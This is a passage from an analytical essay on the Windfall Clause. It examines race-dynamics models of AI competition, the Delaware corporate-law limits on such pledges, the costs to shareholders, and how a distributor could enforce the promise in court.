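Other assumptions matter just as much. One is that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal cancels it. Another is that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, which may be true of a company that trains the most powerful models but is doubtful for one that sells it chips. The good results also depend on giving away most of the prize. O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule takes about 10% in their main examples, and a 10% pledge would raise the leader's safety in the example above only from 0.40 to 0.43.

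Even a large pledge of money might cover only a small part of what the firms are racing for. The prize in the model can include economic power, but a Windfall Clause would leave the winner in control of its technology. If the firms mainly want control, sharing the profits will not make them race much less. The model gives good reason to think that some firms could gain from a very generous clause that bound all of them, but little reason to think that any one firm would sign the modest clause that O'Keefe's group sketched.

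### Paying the public or paying the loser

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a different decision: when to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do every kind of human intellectual work. There are two players, which could be countries or companies. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

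- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same on both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose, for illustration, that *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and π is 0.8. If the winner keeps everything, each player wants to go first once the prize is worth 12.5. But deploying carries an expected loss for the leader until the prize is worth 37.5, and for the two players combined until it is worth 62.5. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". If the follower gets 40% of the prize, neither player wants to go first until the prize reaches 62.5. If the follower gets half, neither has any reason to go first, however large the prize is.

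Tan offers the Windfall Clause as a way to share the prize like this. But the Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose pays a distributor, which spends the money on the public, so the losing competitor might get nothing. Giving money away makes winning less attractive, but paying the loser also makes losing more bearable. If the leader gives 40% to people the follower doesn't care about, then by the same algebra the players want to go first once the prize is worth about 21, far below the threshold of 62.5 when the follower gets that 40%.

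Bova and colleagues get their stronger result for donations by assuming that the losing firms value the donations as much as the winner does. That could be roughly true if the money went to something all the firms cared about, such as curing diseases, but it would be false if the winner spent it on causes its rivals opposed.

### If the chief executive chooses the causes

Critics of the Clause have raised this worry. Shareholders normally own a company's profits, and the chief executive can personally spend only a small part of them. If the Clause let executives choose the causes, the head of a winning firm could direct up to half of its highest profits. Heads of technology companies often have strong political views and disagree with each other. The Clause might then make the race worse, because a chief executive who might accept losing to a company owned by millions of ordinary investors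 could be much less willing to lose to one whose boss would spend trillions of dollars on the other side's causes.

The model of Bova and colleagues supports the worry if the winner and the loser can value the donation differently. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the winner might pledge half the prize and value the money it directs as much as the money it keeps, while the loser regards that spending as 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety would then fall from 0.40 to about 0.31, so the clause would make a disaster more likely.

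The Clause need not work this way. The distributor is a separate body, and one proposal that O'Keefe described to the Future of Life Institute would pay the money to a trust with everyone in the world as an equal beneficiary. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to win their agreement, and that influence could make a firm's rivals more afraid of losing to it.

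Board supervision would help with the worst abuses, such as a donation that mainly benefited the chief executive. It would probably help less with ordinary disagreements about which causes deserve the money, especially where the founders control the company. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people would together hold 50.1% of the votes after the company went public. Letting shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings would remove it from the chief executive's control, but it would look a lot like paying them a dividend that they had to give to charity.

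The best solution is for all the firms to name the same recipients before anyone knows who will win, so that no chief executive has reason to fear a rival's choice of causes. But the competitors would then have to agree on the recipients as well as on signing.

### Signing together

Firms also have a more selfish reason to sign a joint agreement, which is that it would act as insurance for one another's shareholders. Suppose that five firms each have a 20% chance of winning a prize of $5 trillion, and that the losers get nothing. Each firm's shareholders can expect $1 trillion on average, but will most likely end up with nothing. If the winner put half the prize into a pool that all five firms shared equally, the winner would keep $3 trillion and each loser would receive $500 billion. The average would still be $1 trillion, with far less risk.

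This argument doesn't extend to sharing with the public. If the winner gave the same half to people outside the five firms, each firm's average would fall to $500 billion and the losers would still have nothing. The insurance would also be worth little to an investor who already owned shares in all five. It would mainly suit founders and employees, whose wealth is concentrated in a single company.

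Sharing profits with each other would also raise problems under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition. Firms that do so have less reason to compete, and authorities would be right to be suspicious. An agreement to give money to the public is easier to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, an informal group of leading American firms that each gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. They add that the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American antitrust law, has accepted that joint social projects can do good without harming competition.

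Supporters of the Clause must therefore choose between paying the losing firms and paying the public. Paying the losing firms would do most to slow a race, at least in Tan's model, but it carries the greatest antitrust risk. Paying the public is legally safer, but it slows the race only if the losers care about the recipients. Firms could reduce the antitrust risk by each signing separately with the same distributor, on terms that took effect once the others had signed. To be certain the arrangement was legal, they would probably need permission from a regulator or an exemption from a legislature, and the contract would then no longer be a way to avoid relying on governments.

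O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that one attraction of the Clause was how few firms anyone would have to persuade. A small number does make a joint agreement easier to negotiate. But if the agreement needs every serious competitor, any of them can veto it, and the firm furthest ahead has the most reason to do so. If it goes ahead without some of them, investors may move their money to the firms that stayed out.

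### Has any company signed?

No AI company had publicly signed a Windfall Clause by early December 2026, more than six years after O'Keefe's group published its full proposal. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's limit on investors' returns. OpenAI adopted the limit in 2019, when it restructured as a "capped-profit" company, and dropped it in 2025.

Companies have instead made large promises of other kinds. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to helping society cope with AI disruption (Nolan, 2025). A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on ways to share their wealth but had not settled how these would work or who would choose the beneficiaries (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). Some of these offers come from more than generosity, since President Trump had hinted in July at a public "contribution"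 from AI firms (Chow, 2026).

Anthropic's fund has the most in common with a share-based clause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a plan to start with 5% of the company's shares and let the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. 日本時事新聞 reported that the company had transferred the first 5% by 20 November. At $83 a share, that stake was worth about $70 billion.

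This is more than 100 times what O'Keefe's group estimated a Windfall Clause would cost a firm in 2019, and Anthropic committed it after its success no longer looked remote. A high cost therefore does not always deter a board. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and its board can decide each time whether to add more shares. When it announced the plan, the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would benefit. Under a Windfall Clause, an outside distributor would have a right to the money, and the board could not later decide to give less.

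So the record supports only part of the claim that firms will agree to a contract more readily than to a law. At least one leading company has been willing to set aside a great deal of money voluntarily, but none has yet agreed to give anyone an enforceable claim to a share of its future windfall.

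## What the promise costs the firm's other shareholders

When a board signs a Windfall Clause, all the company's shareholders bear the cost, including those who would have refused. Supporters of the contract route need to show that this doesn't wrong the unwilling shareholders, or at least wrongs them less than a compulsory transfer would. Whether they can show this depends largely on how much those shareholders lose.

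### What a holder of 10% gives up

Suppose an investor owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the company signs a share-based clause. To leave the distributor with 5% of all the shares, the company has to issue about 5.3 new ones, because 5.3 is 5% of 105.3. The investor then owns 10 shares out of 105.3, or 9.5%. The general rule is:

new stake = old stake × (1 − distributor's final stake)

| Distributor's final stake | New shares per 100 existing ones | What a 10% holder has left |
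|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 11.1 | 9% |
| 20% | 25 | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | 5% |

The middle column also shows how much, in percent, signing would have to raise the company's value for existing shareholders to break even. Easier hiring and a friendlier government might conceivably add 5.3% to a company's value, but they are very unlikely to double it.

If the new shares carry no votes, an investor who had 10% of the votes still has 10%. A cash clause doesn't change voting power either, but it lowers dividends, or the share price if the company pays no dividends. In the example where a firm earns $5 trillion and owes $488 billion, a 10% shareholder's portion of the pre-tax profit falls from $500 billion to about $451 billion.

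Under either design, shareholders give something up only after the company has done extremely well. Suppose a clause copied the formula for Anthropic's public-benefit fund, which lets the board add 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. An investor whose stake would otherwise have grown from $100 to $150 would have $147, still a 47% gain.

Investors in risky companies count on rare, enormous successes to make up for many failures, so a promise that applies only to enormous successes may take the part of the return they care about most. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that windfall profits are too unlikely to make up much of a firm's present value, but they acknowledge in a footnote that research on venture capital, where a few companies produce most of the gains, suggests otherwise.

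### Delaware's rules on corporate gifts

In the early years of the corporation, courts held that boards had no power to give to charity, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122*. Section 122(9) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* now lets every company donate to charity, science, education or the public welfare, even if its charter doesn't mention donations, and sets no limit on their size.

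Directors must still use this power in the company's interest. The business judgment rule makes it hard for a shareholder to prove that they haven't, unless the directors had a personal interest. A director who also worked for the distributor would probably lose this protection. One who only sat on the distributor's board might keep it, judging by the cases O'Keefe and colleagues found.

Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable. This test comes from a 1969 case about Girard Henderson, who controlled a company called Alexander Dawson. He had asked its board to give a foundation $528,000 of stock to pay for a camp for underprivileged boys, and his ex-wife's holding company, a large shareholder, sued. The court upheld the gift, which was less than 3% of the company's income that year (about $19.1 million, according to Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*). It called the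 tax code's limits on charitable deductions a helpful guide to what is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a general limit of 10% of a company's taxable income.

*Sullivan v. Hammer* tested how much of a company's money its board could give away. Armand Hammer, the chairman and chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, and his foundation owned a large art collection, and in 1988 he proposed that the company build a museum for it. *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on appeal, describes the plan the directors approved. Occidental would spend about $50 million on construction, including a parking garage for itself, and $35.6 million on an annuity to help run the museum. The museum would bear Hammer's name and pay no rent for 30 years. Occidental had earned $574 million before tax in 1988, so the two sums came to about 15% of that year's pre-tax earnings.

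Several shareholders sued. Two settled in return for naming the building after the company and placing limits on the company's future gifts to Hammer's charities. Others, including CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, objected to the settlement. They argued that the gift was too large and that at least four of the eight outside directors who had approved it had close ties to Hammer.

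The Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most disputes about company law, approved the settlement in 1990 with obvious reluctance. The judge wrote that a member of the directors' committee might well have voted against the museum. But he thought the business judgment rule would very probably protect the directors and that the gift was within the range of reasonableness. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of Occidental's income or between 15% and 17%, and neither he nor the Supreme Court settled the question.

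If a company can spend this much on a museum for its chief executive's paintings, a promise to help people who lose their jobs to AI should have a fair chance in court. O'Keefe and colleagues add that no American court has struck down a corporate gift in the handful of modern challenges they found. But *Sullivan* is weaker support than it seems, because the case settled without a trial. The Court of Chancery decided only whether the settlement was reasonable given the weakness of the claims, and the Supreme Court decided only whether that ruling was an abuse of discretion. Occidental also got concrete benefits in return, including seats on the museum's board and the use of a museum next door to its headquarters.

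### Judging the promise on the day of signing

A payment of hundreds of billions of dollars is very different from an ordinary corporate gift. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the Clause by whether the directors could reasonably accept its expected cost on the day they signed, rather than by what the firm ends up paying. That expected cost is small for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall.

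"The Windfall Clause" compares the promise to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. That was their fair value at the time, so using the options immediately would have earned him nothing. Earlier that year investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. In 2012 and 2013 he used the options to buy 120 million shares, paying $7.2 million for stock worth about $5.3 billion. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options became valuable only because the company grew enormously.

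The comparison holds for timing, but Facebook's shareholders got more in return. Options give a chief executive a reason to raise the share price, which benefits the other shareholders, whereas a Windfall Clause gives managers no extra reason to earn a windfall. Delaware also has a specific test for gifts, which a grant of options to an employee doesn't have to meet.

The report's notes cite a closer precedent, a 2007 Delaware case about benefits that Tyson Foods had promised to provide to a consultant's wife after his death. Like a Windfall Clause, the promise might have cost the company a great deal or nothing. The court said that the relevant cost was the risk the company took on when it made the contract, not the amount it later paid.

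Under the illustrative schedule, the Clause might survive even if a judge assessed it in hindsight. The $488 billion payment is 9.8% of the firm's profits, just within the 10% guide if taxable income matches reported profit. A firm whose profits equalled 5% of gross world product would owe about 16% of them, roughly the share the objectors said Occidental was giving. Judging the promise as of the day it was signed matters most if the schedule is steeper, or if profits are so high that much of the money falls in the 50% bracket. A judge might still be more concerned about a firm owing 10% of $5 trillion every year than about Occidental funding a single museum.

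O'Keefe and colleagues reject the idea that a board might be free to sign the Clause but forbidden to honour it because the payment would be an unreasonable gift. Directors often make decisions that are reasonable at the time but turn out badly, and the company still has to pay. Their reasoning seems right, since the later board would be paying a debt rather than making a new gift.

### When a windfall is no longer remote

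A court can still judge the promise by its expected cost when large profits become likely, but that cost is then much higher. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this limit, writing that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent".

No AI developer is that close, but the leading ones are no longer in the position the report described. Under the same assumptions that gave a cost of $649 million in 2019, a 2% chance of a windfall in ten years puts the cost at $34 billion. Whether that is reasonable depends on what it is compared with. A company that makes a loss may have no taxable income, so 10% of its taxable income would be zero. But $34 billion is about 2.4% of the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic was worth when it went public. In *Sullivan*, the Court of Chancery considered Occidental's net worth as well as its income. No Delaware court has decided which measure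 to use for a promise like the Windfall Clause.

Directors would also have trouble arguing that a windfall was remote if they had told investors the opposite. For example, a company that raised money by predicting that its systems would do most of the world's work would struggle to convince a judge that it put the chance of enormous profits at only 1%.

A high expected cost would not automatically make the promise illegal. Judges applying the business judgment rule mainly look at how directors reached a decision, so a board might still win in court if it had no personal interest in the promise, valued it carefully and could plausibly explain the benefits. But the board would need to believe that better hiring, a better reputation and lower political risk were worth roughly $34 billion to the company.

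A deeper difficulty with sharing profits by contract is that the Clause is meant to move money from shareholders to the public, but an ordinary company's directors can defend it only as benefiting the company. Shareholders have little reason to object if they gain more than they lose, but if the Clause clearly costs them more than it brings in, the directors' decision is legally doubtful. A legislature doesn't face this constraint, because a tax doesn't have to benefit the people who pay it.

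O'Keefe and colleagues offer a partial answer: shareholders and the public value distant payments differently. At their 10% discount rate, a dollar due in 41 years costs shareholders about 1.3 cents today. A public body that discounted at 2% would value the same dollar at about 44 cents, more than thirty times as much. A promise can therefore cost shareholders very little and still be valuable to the public. The gap is much smaller for a payment due in ten years, which costs shareholders 35 cents on the dollar and is worth 82 cents to the public body, a little over twice as much.

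### Henry Ford and Craigslist

A lawsuit against the Ford Motor Company shows what can happen when a company's controlling shareholder openly puts other aims ahead of profit. In 1916 the company had a surplus of more than $100 million, but Henry Ford, its majority shareholder, stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to expand production, cut the price of cars and spread the benefits of industry to more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends, ruling that directors must run a business primarily for its shareholders' profit. But the judges let the expansion go ahead, because they didn't consider themselves business experts.

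Ford would have had a stronger case if he had argued that cheaper cars would attract more customers and make more money in the long run, instead of stressing that the company had already made too much. A board that signed a Windfall Clause purely out of love for humanity, and recorded this in its minutes, would take a similar risk. The board would be safer recording what it expected the company to gain. This is slightly awkward, because the company gets more goodwill if people believe it is being generous.

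*Dodge v. Ford* doesn't bind Delaware courts, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention it only as an example of early hostility to corporate giving. *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware case, is harder to dismiss. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist and ran it largely as a community service. eBay, which owned 28.4%, wanted the site to make more money. The two men adopted a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive for an investor to build a large stake. They also offered new shares to any holder who gave the company first refusal on its stock, which suited them but not eBay. eBay's stake fell to just under 25%.

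The Court of Chancery cancelled both measures. It held that the directors of a for-profit company can't adopt a policy meant to avoid maximising the company's value for its shareholders. The underlying rule still applies to ordinary Delaware companies, whose directors may consider other groups "only insofar as doing so advances stockholders’ pecuniary interests" (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction*, 2026).

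A Windfall Clause should fare better in court than the Craigslist plan did. Newmark and Buckmaster were protecting their own control and receiving new shares, so the court examined their conduct more strictly than it would have under the business judgment rule. Under a share-based clause, the directors receive nothing and every existing holder loses the same fraction of their stake. The Craigslist case would become a serious threat if a founder gave voting shares to a friendly distributor to keep other investors from gaining influence. Issuing non-voting shares would largely avoid this problem.

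An ordinary company's board can probably sign a modest clause while a windfall is remote, if it has business reasons and records them. It has much less freedom to make a promise it knows is a large sacrifice.

### What changes for a public benefit corporation

The law is more favourable to a Windfall Clause if the signatory is a public benefit corporation. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. The board could defend the clause as serving that public benefit, without having to show that it would leave shareholders better off.

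The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case about a sale of control (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). When control of an ordinary company is sold, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. This is called the *Revlon* duty, after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company. The court held that the duty does not apply to directors of a public benefit corporation, because it conflicts with their duty to balance several interests.

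O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a share-based clause giving the distributor a controlling stake would probably trigger the *Revlon* duty to get the best price for control. That duty is hard to meet when the recipient pays nothing. They suggested keeping the stake below control or using non-voting shares. A public benefit corporation now has less reason to worry about the best-price rule, but a court might still see a gift of control as a failure to balance its shareholders' interests.

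The ruling was about a sale, so it supports a gift only indirectly. It also did not free directors from considering shareholders. The court called their standard of conduct "slightly different" from the ordinary one, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). A board that promised away nearly all future profits would still struggle to show that it had balanced shareholders' interests against others.

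Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business since its restructuring in 2025. But Nvidia, the technology company nearest to a windfall, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. It could convert if its shareholders voted for it. Cooley notes that Delaware made this easier in 2020 by dropping the supermajority requirement and ending dissenting shareholders' right to make the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. Shareholders would get to vote before the board gained more freedom to be generous, though those who voted against converting would still have to accept the majority's decision.

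### Early and late shareholders

The cost of a promise falls mainly on the people who own shares when the company makes it. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its shares trade at $100. It signs a clause with an expected cost of $20 billion, and investors expect no benefits in return. The share price should fall to $98. Existing holders lose $2 a share, and they can't avoid the loss by selling, because buyers will now pay only $98. Someone who buys at that price will receive less if a windfall arrives than they would have without the clause, but the lower price compensates them for that risk.

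Late shareholders therefore have very little to complain about, as long as the company published the terms and investors could roughly estimate the cost. Early shareholders have a better complaint. They did agree to let directors run the company, knowing that directors sometimes make decisions some owners dislike, but anyone who buys shares also knows that governments can change taxes. A tax that legislators debate for years will also affect the share price before it passes, so later buyers pay less for their shares with a tax too.

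Directors owe shareholders a duty and need some reason to think the promise is good for the company, while legislators answer to voters, many of whom own no shares. This difference distinguishes contracts from laws better than consent or the share price does, since neither of those separates them clearly enough to support the argument. The directors' duty gives shareholders real protection against a bad contract, and it also limits how much a contract can take from them for the public.

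A company can reduce the unfairness by signing early. If the founders sign before they raise outside money, every outside investor knows about the promise before buying. Anthropic could have signed before it went public in November 2026, and people who bought at $83 a share would then have taken the promise into account. If it signed now, those people would have bought without knowing about the promise. The timing matters even more for employees of private companies, who often can't freely sell their shares if they dislike the promise.

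Shareholders sometimes also have a vote on the promise. A Delaware board can issue only as many shares as the charter authorises, so a clause that doubled the number of shares might need shareholders to amend the charter. *England & Wales & Windfalls* points out that unsupportive shareholders in an English company could in practice block a share-based clause if the company's articles didn't already allow one. This wouldn't matter for Google DeepMind, because Alphabet owns all of it. Requiring a shareholder vote would make the promise fairer, but it would also make firms less likely to adopt it.

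The shareholders are not all billionaires. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic's success. A pension fund with 0.1% of a company worth $1.4 trillion holds $1.4 billion of its shares. If a distributor received 5% of the company, the fund would lose $70 million, which is the same fraction of its stake that the founders would lose of theirs.

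O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and call the Clause an imperfect tool for reaching wealthy shareholders. A tax on individuals could charge a founder more than a retired teacher, which a charge on the company can't do. But three things make the flaw less serious. Public pensions in the United States usually pay a fixed amount based on salary and years of service, so a lower return affects the government that funds the plan before it affects retired people. The distributor could also give some of the money back to people who depend on pensions. And since wealthy people own most shares, they would still bear most of the cost.

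### Would investors go elsewhere?

If investors prefer firms that never signed, the Clause could hand the AI race to the companies least willing to share.

The most obvious version of this worry is exaggerated, because share prices adjust. Suppose the company in the earlier example, worth $1 trillion before signing and $980 billion after, wants to raise $100 billion. The promise increases the stake it must sell to new investors from about 9.1% of the enlarged company to about 9.3%. The new investors get as good a deal as before, and the existing shareholders bear the difference.

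A cash clause does more damage to the company's decisions about what to build. Suppose the company can spend $100 billion on a new AI system, and its investors would want at least $120 billion back. If the income arrives in windfall years and falls in the 20% bracket, the system has to bring in $150 billion for investors to keep $120 billion. A rival that hasn't signed needs only $120 billion, so it will build some systems that the company has to turn down.

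This disadvantage depends on timing. If the company were already in the 20% bracket when it spent the money, and could deduct all the spending at once, its payment to the distributor that year would fall by $20 billion. Shareholders would then put in only $80 billion and need only $96 billion back, so the system would again have to bring in just $120 billion. The Clause therefore discourages investment most in companies that spend heavily now in the hope of a windfall later, which is roughly the position of the leading AI developers.

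Shares avoid much of this cost. If the distributor already owns its shares, new investors pay a price that reflects its stake. But if the company will issue the distributor's shares only after a windfall, new investors would face dilution just when their investment had paid off. O'Keefe and colleagues would give these investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

For instance, the distributor might be due 10% of the ordinary shares, while new investors hold preferred shares with a right to the first $150 billion that the company pays out. If it pays out $1 trillion, the new investors receive $150 billion. The distributor receives 10% of the remaining $850 billion, or $85 billion, and the other ordinary shareholders receive $765 billion. The clause costs the new investors nothing, but they may not be satisfied, since people who fund AI companies usually hope for more than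 a fixed sum. The company could instead give them a prior claim to a percentage of all future profits, but this would leave less for the distributor just when profits were highest.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a modest promise doesn't deter investors. It announced its 5% share pledge in October 2026, and the next month it sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But Anthropic still owns the fund that holds the pledged shares. Investors might be more wary of a company that owed an outsider 20% of its highest profits.

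## Whether the promise is binding and who can sue on it

A distributor can collect only if a court treats the promise as binding and somebody is able and willing to sue the firm. Lawyers can make the promise binding almost anywhere with careful drafting. It is harder to guarantee that the distributor, which may be weak or too friendly with the firm, will insist on being paid.

### Giving something in return

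American and English courts normally enforce a promise only if each side gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. If a firm promises a builder $1 million for an office, the builder's work is consideration for the money. If the firm promises a stranger $1 million as a gift, the stranger has given nothing and usually can't sue if the firm doesn't pay.

Drennan (2015), in *Charitable Pledges*, gives several reasons for not enforcing promises of gifts. People make them in emotional moments or to impress others, the recipient may turn out to be ungrateful, and a dishonest person can easily invent an informal promise. Few of these reasons apply to a Windfall Clause, which a board would approve in writing after taking legal advice. A firm that wanted to escape the clause could still argue that it had received nothing in return for its promise.

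The simplest solution is to give the distributor real duties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could set up charitable programmes and publicise the firm's generosity. The two sides don't have to exchange equal value, so modest duties could support a promise of hundreds of billions of dollars. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) describes a Maryland case in which naming a scholarship fund after the donor was enough.

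English courts are just as lenient about the value of what each side gives. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests that, in return for its promise, the firm could receive a small payment or help with its other charitable grants. It advises against using publicity for this purpose, because the British competition authority might see a well-publicised promise as an invitation to rivals to hold back too, which could make the contract void. A clause that might come before an English court should therefore rest on a duty other than publicity.

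If several AI firms sign together, each firm's promise might also count as consideration for the others' promises. The California Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1874 for a group of donors who had pledged money for a college. New York's highest court rejected it in 1889, so the argument is useful only as a backup.

### Relying on the promise

A distributor that gives nothing in return has to rely on promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise binding because someone reasonably acted on it. The best-known version is section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law. Under section 90, a promise is binding if the person making it should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A subsection removes the need to prove that anyone acted on a pledge to charity.

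O'Keefe and colleagues rely on this subsection when they conclude that the Clause would bind a firm even if the distributor gave nothing in return. But the *Restatement* is not law until a court adopts it, and Abely found that only New Jersey and Iowa seemed to have adopted the charity rule without qualification. Most courts still look for some reliance on the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that courts in California and New York do, and argue that setting up a distributor or persuading other firms to sign would be enough reliance.

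Delaware also requires reliance, according to its Supreme Court's decision in *Danby v. Osteopathic Hospital Ass'n of Delaware* (1954). Danby, the president of a hospital association, had agreed to guarantee up to $55,000 of its bank loans. He grew unhappy with changes to the building plans, resigned, and tried to withdraw the unused part of the guarantee. The court let the association use it because the association had already signed construction contracts. The court wrote that "a bare promise to a charity is at first revocable", but that it stops being revocable once the charity has taken on commitments it can't escape without substantial injury.

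A distributor could easily be in a weaker position than the hospital, because it might spend 20 years waiting for a windfall with only a small office that it could close at little cost. Planning to spend the money may not be enough to make the promise binding. According to PastPaperHero's *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo*, a Massachusetts court in 1989 refused to enforce an oral pledge of $25,000 to a synagogue that had budgeted the money but hadn't spent any of it. The small early payments that O'Keefe's group recommends would help, because a distributor could use them to start programmes that depended on the firm's continued support.

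*Danby* also suggests that a later increase in a promise may be harder to enforce. Danby had first guaranteed $40,000 and added the other $15,000 after building began. The judges had trouble identifying what the association had done in reliance on the increase, but left the question for trial because Danby's lawyers had raised it too late. A firm that promised a small amount and later agreed to a larger one could likewise argue that no one had relied on the increase, so the distributor should give something new in return for each increase.

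The favourable treatment of charitable pledges probably also depends on the recipient being a charity. In 2019 the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a dead man's $20 million pledge to a partnership that ran a golf course. According to Justia's *In re Estate of Ryan* (2019), the court reasoned in part that the partnership was not a charitable or educational institution. This could matter for a distributor that passed its money to governments or held it in trust for everyone in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether such a trust would qualify as charitable.

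In England a distributor can't sue on promissory estoppel. But English courts will enforce a deed, a document signed with special formalities, even if the recipient gives nothing in return. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests using a deed and also giving the distributor duties, in case either the deed or the duties fail to make the promise binding.

All these difficulties are easy to avoid, and American judges tend to favour charities. Drennan cites a count of more than 300 American cases on charitable pledges since 1817, in which the courts generally enforced the pledge. He also found that about 95% of standard pledge forms don't clearly state whether the donor is legally bound. A Windfall Clause can state in one sentence that the company is bound. If it also gives the distributor some real duties, the contract would probably be valid.

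### Who can take the firm to court

The distributor can sue because it is a party to the contract. Drennan thinks that if the distributor is a charity, its directors probably have a duty to sue for missed payments. The distributor would still have to pay for the case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract should make the firm cover the distributor's legal fees. But if the firm had to pay only after losing, the distributor might run out of money first. It would be safer for the firm to put money into a separate legal fund when it signs the contract.

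The contract can also give other people the right to sue. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties meant to give that outsider a legal right, and English law has a similar rule. The parties could name a few large charities or international organisations, which would have the money and motive to bring a case. Giving the right to everyone in the world would be impractical, since the firm could face a very large number of lawsuits and would probably refuse to sign. Without clear wording, a court would probably rule that members of the public benefit from the contract only incidentally and cannot enforce it.

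In the United States, each state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf, but this gives the public limited help against the firm. Drennan cites draft principles from the American Law Institute under which an attorney general would not sue a donor over an unpaid pledge, but might sue the charity's board for failing to collect it. An attorney general could therefore put pressure on a distributor that failed to collect what the firm had pledged, but only if the attorney general was willing to devote time and political capital to it.

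O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general often have little incentive to pursue badly run charities. They borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that a charity's charter should give an outside body, which he calls a "contract plaintiff", the right to monitor and sue the charity's managers. O'Keefe's group wanted contract plaintiffs to make sure that a distributor spent its money properly, but such plaintiffs would be just as useful against a distributor that didn't try to collect the money.

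Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how uncertain the right to sue can be when nobody has written it down. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and later argued that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce its terms, and let Musk try to prove that he had created one (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*). In May a jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed the claim (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

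Under a Windfall Clause, the donor is the firm, so letting donors sue would mostly help the firm rather than the public. The firm might sue to harass a distributor whose spending it disliked. The public would benefit more from another part of the ruling, in which Gonzalez Rogers relied on a 1964 California case that lets a charity's trustees sue to protect it. If most of a distributor's trustees wanted to excuse the firm from its promise, a trustee who disagreed might be able to sue.

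### When both parties want to change the contract

A contract is harder to cancel than a promise in a company's own charter because an outsider must consent, but this gives very little protection if the outsider agrees too easily. The two parties can generally rewrite or end their contract whenever they both want to, even if it forbids amendments, since they can agree to delete that term too. The distributor can also waive a payment, which means giving up its right to the money without changing the contract.

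A small amendment could save the firm a lot of money. In the example where it earns $5 trillion and owes $488 billion, cutting the 20% rate to 2% would reduce the bill to about $71 billion. If the firm chose the distributor's directors, it could choose people who would accept the cut. A fund that the firm owned outright, as Anthropic owns its public-benefit fund, would offer even less protection against such a cut.

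Charity directors who gave up $417 billion for nothing would clearly breach their duties, and an attorney general could sue them. A settlement would be much harder to challenge. Suppose the firm disputes the debt, threatens ten years of appeals, and offers $130 billion to end the case. If the directors think they have a 25% chance of winning the full $488 billion, the claim is worth about $122 billion to them before legal costs, so they have good reason to accept. An outsider would struggle to tell whether they had estimated their chances honestly or done the firm a favour.

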